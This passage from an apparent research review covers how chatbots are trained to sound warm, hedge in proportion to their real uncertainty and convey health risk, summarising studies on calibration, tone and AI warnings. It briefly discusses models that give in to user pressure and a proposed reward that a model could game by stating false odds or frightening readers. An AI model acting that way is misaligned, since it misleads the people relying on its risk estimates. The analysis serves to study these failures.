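The choice of training conversations may matter as much as how they are rewritten. In most chat logs, a friendly answer also does what the user wants, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to be compliant. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried to separate warmth from compliance in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 exchanges so that the user was blunt and sceptical and the chatbot replied in a warm, calming way. They then trained four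 small models on these exchanges and compared them with models that had ordinary warmth training.

The models trained on calming replies complied with harmful requests less often. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models after correction for multiple comparisons. All four also sounded warmer than before training. When Cheung and Yang rewrote only the users' messages, most of the safety benefit remained, but two of the models sounded less warm than before training.

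This suggests that the harm of warmth training depends partly on how the data are built, but it doesn't show that calming replies protect accuracy. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang compared them only with the scores of models without this training, so ordinary warmth training might have lowered scores by more or by less. The safety tests looked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a model trained to be soothing might use more often anyway. In a check of 100 rewrites, 5 didn't preserve the original content.

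The same idea could apply to false reassurance. A training example might pair a user who writes "It's only heartburn, so don't send me to a doctor" with a kind answer that still advises going today. Such training would be useful because most models in Mishra and colleagues' study eventually gave in to this kind of pressure from stubborn caregivers, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Matching hedges to the model's uncertainty

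Unlike warmth, hesitancy is useless if a developer adds it equally to every answer, because a hedge helps only if it appears more often on mistakes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging hedges by what readers conclude from them. It defines a model as well calibrated for a particular reader if, for example, 40 per cent of the things that reader thinks 40 per cent likely after reading the answer turn out to be true.

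They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. First they sampled many answers to each question, had another model summarise them in one paragraph that gave a confidence level for each claim, and trained Llama to write such paragraphs. In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

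The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people with some symptom have heart trouble, and the reader puts the chance at *p*. The average reward is:

0.1 × ln(*p*) + 0.9 × ln(1 − *p*)

If the true chance is 10 per cent, the model's expected logarithmic score is −0.38 when the reader thinks the chance is 3 per cent, −0.33 when they think it is 10 per cent and −0.55 when they think it is 40 per cent. The model scores best when the reader ends up with the true figure, so it scores worse if its answer soothes or frightens the reader into a different estimate.

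When people read the paragraphs, their forecasts were significantly better calibrated than forecasts from a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to biomedical questions. However, many of the model's statements were plain percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", so tone could have little effect. Band and colleagues also told readers to set aside what they already knew, which someone who has had heartburn before won't do.

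In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) applied a similar idea to the whole manner of an answer, including authoritative tone and extra detail. They trained three models based on both whether each answer was right and whether a simulated listener would accept it. After training, the difference between how the models sounded when right and when wrong was larger, and they declined to answer more often.

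Eikema and colleagues' own method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, doesn't need a reader or a list of right answers. It measures a model's confidence in a statement much as Liu and Cohan did, by the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it. If the model answers a question ten times, and six of the other nine answers are compatible with the first, its confidence in the first answer is 0.67. A table based on how people interpret probability words converts this number to "likely". Another model works the word into the sentence, or a template adds "It is likely" at the end, and the original model trains on the results.

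Eikema and colleagues measured success with a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = 1 − |how sure the answer sounds − the model's confidence|

They averaged this over different levels of confidence, so a model scores about 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to its confidence. The table shows their results for OLMo2 13B.

| | Original model | Told to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
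|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (PopQA) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Right answers, PopQA | 23.6% | 24.9% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Right answers, Natural Questions | 44.7% | 48.0% | 41.4% | 41.1% |
| Right answers, TriviaQA | 66.1% | 69.2% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Training improved the hedges far more than an instruction to express uncertainty did, but it lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 points compared with the original model. The accuracy gap is larger when the trained model is compared with the instructed one, which got more questions right than the original.

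The hedges could also contradict the answers. PopQA is hard, so the model was often guessing, and once it had learned to put the hedge in the sentence, it called more than half of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". In a medical answer, this could be worse than saying nothing. If a model gives a different cause each time someone asks about a tight chest, its confidence in "a strained muscle" is low, so following the table, it would write that a strained muscle is unlikely or impossible. The user would reasonably take that as bad news about their heart, even though the hedge reflected only the model's inconsistent answers.

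Overconfidence is more dangerous than excessive caution. A model that gives a strained muscle as the cause in nine out of ten answers will call that cause very likely, whatever the true chance of heart trouble.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct for this by using questions with known answers. Their method leaves the model as it is and edits each answer afterwards:

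1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the system estimates its confidence, for instance from how many answers mean the same thing.
2. A formula fitted to earlier questions adjusts that figure. If the model was right only 60 per cent of the time when it seemed 90 per cent confident, the formula lowers 90 to about 60.
3. The system looks up five hedging expressions that readers should take to mean roughly the adjusted figure.
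4. Another model rewrites the answer using those expressions as a guide.

Across five models and three sets of questions, this reduced the researchers' measure of unfaithfulness by up to 66 per cent and calibration error by up to 58 per cent, when the formula came from the same kind of question. The gains varied a lot, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, unfaithfulness fell by only 10 to 22 per cent on average.

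The "readers" were three small language models, which Yeh and colleagues had checked against human ratings. Models and people can disagree about words like "possible", so the improvement for human readers could be smaller. In the last step, a model could also change the content again, so a developer would have to check the edited answer for missing advice as well as check its hedge.

None of these methods covers how a model should describe the risk of an outcome that is inherently uncertain. A model may be justifiably confident that the chance of heart trouble is about one in ten, and adding "possibly" would only make that estimate less clear.

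### Rewarding readers' judgements of risk

Band and colleagues' reward could be extended from trivia to danger if researchers knew what happened to each patient. Often they don't, because people who stay at home may never get a diagnosis. A panel of doctors could supply a reference risk instead. The following objective is a proposal, and nobody has trained a model on it:

score = accuracy − λ × |perceived risk − reference risk|

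Accuracy is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Perceived risk is the probability readers give to a serious cause after reading the answer, and λ sets how much their misjudgement counts. There is no term for worry, because nobody can say how much worry is correct. If the risk-as-feelings theory is right, omitting worry leaves out much of what makes people act.

The distance penalises answers that make readers overestimate the risk as well as those that make them underestimate it, but the objective could still reward alarmism. Suppose the reference risk is 10 per cent, λ is 1, and readers tend to discount what a chatbot tells them. The numbers in the table are invented.

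| Answer | Readers' estimate | Score if accuracy covers only the advice | Score if it also covers the stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About one in ten", stated plainly | 4% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "About one in four" | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| "About one in ten", with a vivid account of sudden death | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If training checks only the advice for accuracy, a model gets more reward by giving false odds. Checking the stated risk as well fixes that, but a vivid answer still gets more reward than a plain one. Some people would call the vivid answer good communication, since readers end up with the right figure. Others would object to frightening people for their own good, and the training objective can't resolve that disagreement.

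Developers might also want to penalise underestimates more heavily, because a missed emergency is worse than a needless visit. If they penalised an underestimate 17 times as heavily as an equal overestimate, and frightening wording raised everyone's estimate by the same amount, the best-scoring answer would leave only one reader in 18 underestimating the risk and nearly all the others too worried.

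The training objective could also produce answers that suit only one audience. A model trained on a panel of young online workers would learn to write for people like them. Averaging across readers can also hide errors. If the true risk is 10 per cent, and anxious readers put it at 18 while an equal number of stoical readers put it at 2, the average is correct even though every reader is wrong. Scoring each reader separately would expose the problem, but one answer still couldn't suit both groups. If the training uses a simulated reader, the model may learn phrases that work only on the simulation. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising their model for drifting too far from its earlier writing.

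If a developer tried this, it would be sensible to use the action gap only for testing, not in the reward. Tests with readers could then show whether better risk estimates had led to better decisions.

### Letting the stakes set the tone

A developer could train a chatbot to judge how bad the outcome might be and how soon the user needs to act, then choose a tone to match, so that it sounds different when answering about chest pain than about a recipe. Shi and colleagues built a training set partly along these lines, assigning each subject a direct, firm, professional or warm tone. Subject is only a rough guide to stakes, though, since questions about a twitching eyelid and a tight chest are both medical.

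The main weakness of matching tone to risk is that one misjudgement can make both the advice and the tone wrong. If a model misclassified an asthma attack as a minor problem, it would describe it in a relaxed tone, so the people who most needed a warning would get a gentle answer. Users might also learn to associate a serious tone with danger, and then assume that a friendly tone means they are safe.

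A model that changes its tone to suit the subject could also change the risk it states. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the subject alone affected how well and how consistently models matched words to the same probabilities. The subject had less effect when the models received summary figures instead of raw estimates. It would therefore be safer to set the likelihood first, preferably as a number, and adjust the tone afterwards.

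A simpler safeguard is to put the urgent instruction first, in plain words, whatever the tone. A warm version of the chest-tightness answer could then run:

> See a doctor today. Tightness that comes on with effort and stops with rest can be a sign of heart trouble. It can also come from a strained muscle, heartburn or anxiety. If the pain returns and does not stop after a few minutes' rest, call 999. I'm sorry you had such a rotten morning.

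When an answer opens with the advice, someone who reads only the first sentence still knows what to do, and the advice doesn't get lost among expressions of sympathy. None of the experiments described earlier varied the order alone, so the case for putting advice first rests on common sense. An instruction with no reason before it may sound more like a command, so the reason should follow at once. If the advice is wrong, putting it first also makes the mistake more prominent.

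### Explicit warnings about the AI

Developers can also have the answer state a risk outright instead of implying it through tone. A warning about the symptom, such as "this can be a sign of heart trouble", is part of the answer's content. A warning about the chatbot, such as "AI can make mistakes", is about the risk of relying on its advice. Denecke and Gabarron's vignettes could not show whether such disclaimers help.

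In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough warning than the usual one-line disclaimer in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a poor health answer. Some cards were specific to health, and some came with an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then read the same five conversations about health.

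| Average rating out of 5 | One-line disclaimer | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. The cards did not significantly change people's confidence about when to rely on AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.35 standard deviations to an increase of 0.07, so a useful improvement is very unlikely. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how, which Zhou and colleagues call "caution without clear action".

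Among those who saw only the disclaimer, participants who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to everyone else's. With the cards, only participants who knew more about the models became more confident in their decisions. The comparison by knowledge rests on a two-question quiz, so it needs repeating. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions, but had no clear effect on their preference for AI as company when lonely.

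Lower trust can also lead people to ignore good advice, so it isn't automatically safer. Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about their decisions, but not whether the decisions were good. Participants also had to spend several seconds on each card and write down their thoughts, which few people would be willing to do before asking about a physical pain.

A warning might be more useful if it appeared only on doubtful answers. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses another company's model to check every answer from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and claims that are probably made up. A coloured label below the answer shows the result, and users can click it for the reason. Forty-five frequent users had the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems without showing them in the first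 week and displayed the labels in the second.

Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7 per cent of flagged answers in the first week and 10.8 per cent in the second, a difference that was not significant. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often while the labels were visible.

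One explanation is that some people let the extension do the checking. One participant said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". The checking model was not reliable enough for that. In a test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers about whether there was any problem in only 75. It also flagged more than two-thirds of answers in conversations about physical health, too many for the flags to help users decide which answers to doubt. Most of these flags appeared because the user seemed to be relying on the chatbot for medical judgement.

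Everyone saw the labels in the same week, so the comparison can't separate their effect from other changes between the two weeks. A better trial would randomly assign people to see the labels or not, and would record what they did after both flagged and unflagged answers. If the labels made people check flagged answers more but trust unflagged mistakes more, the extension could leave them no safer overall.
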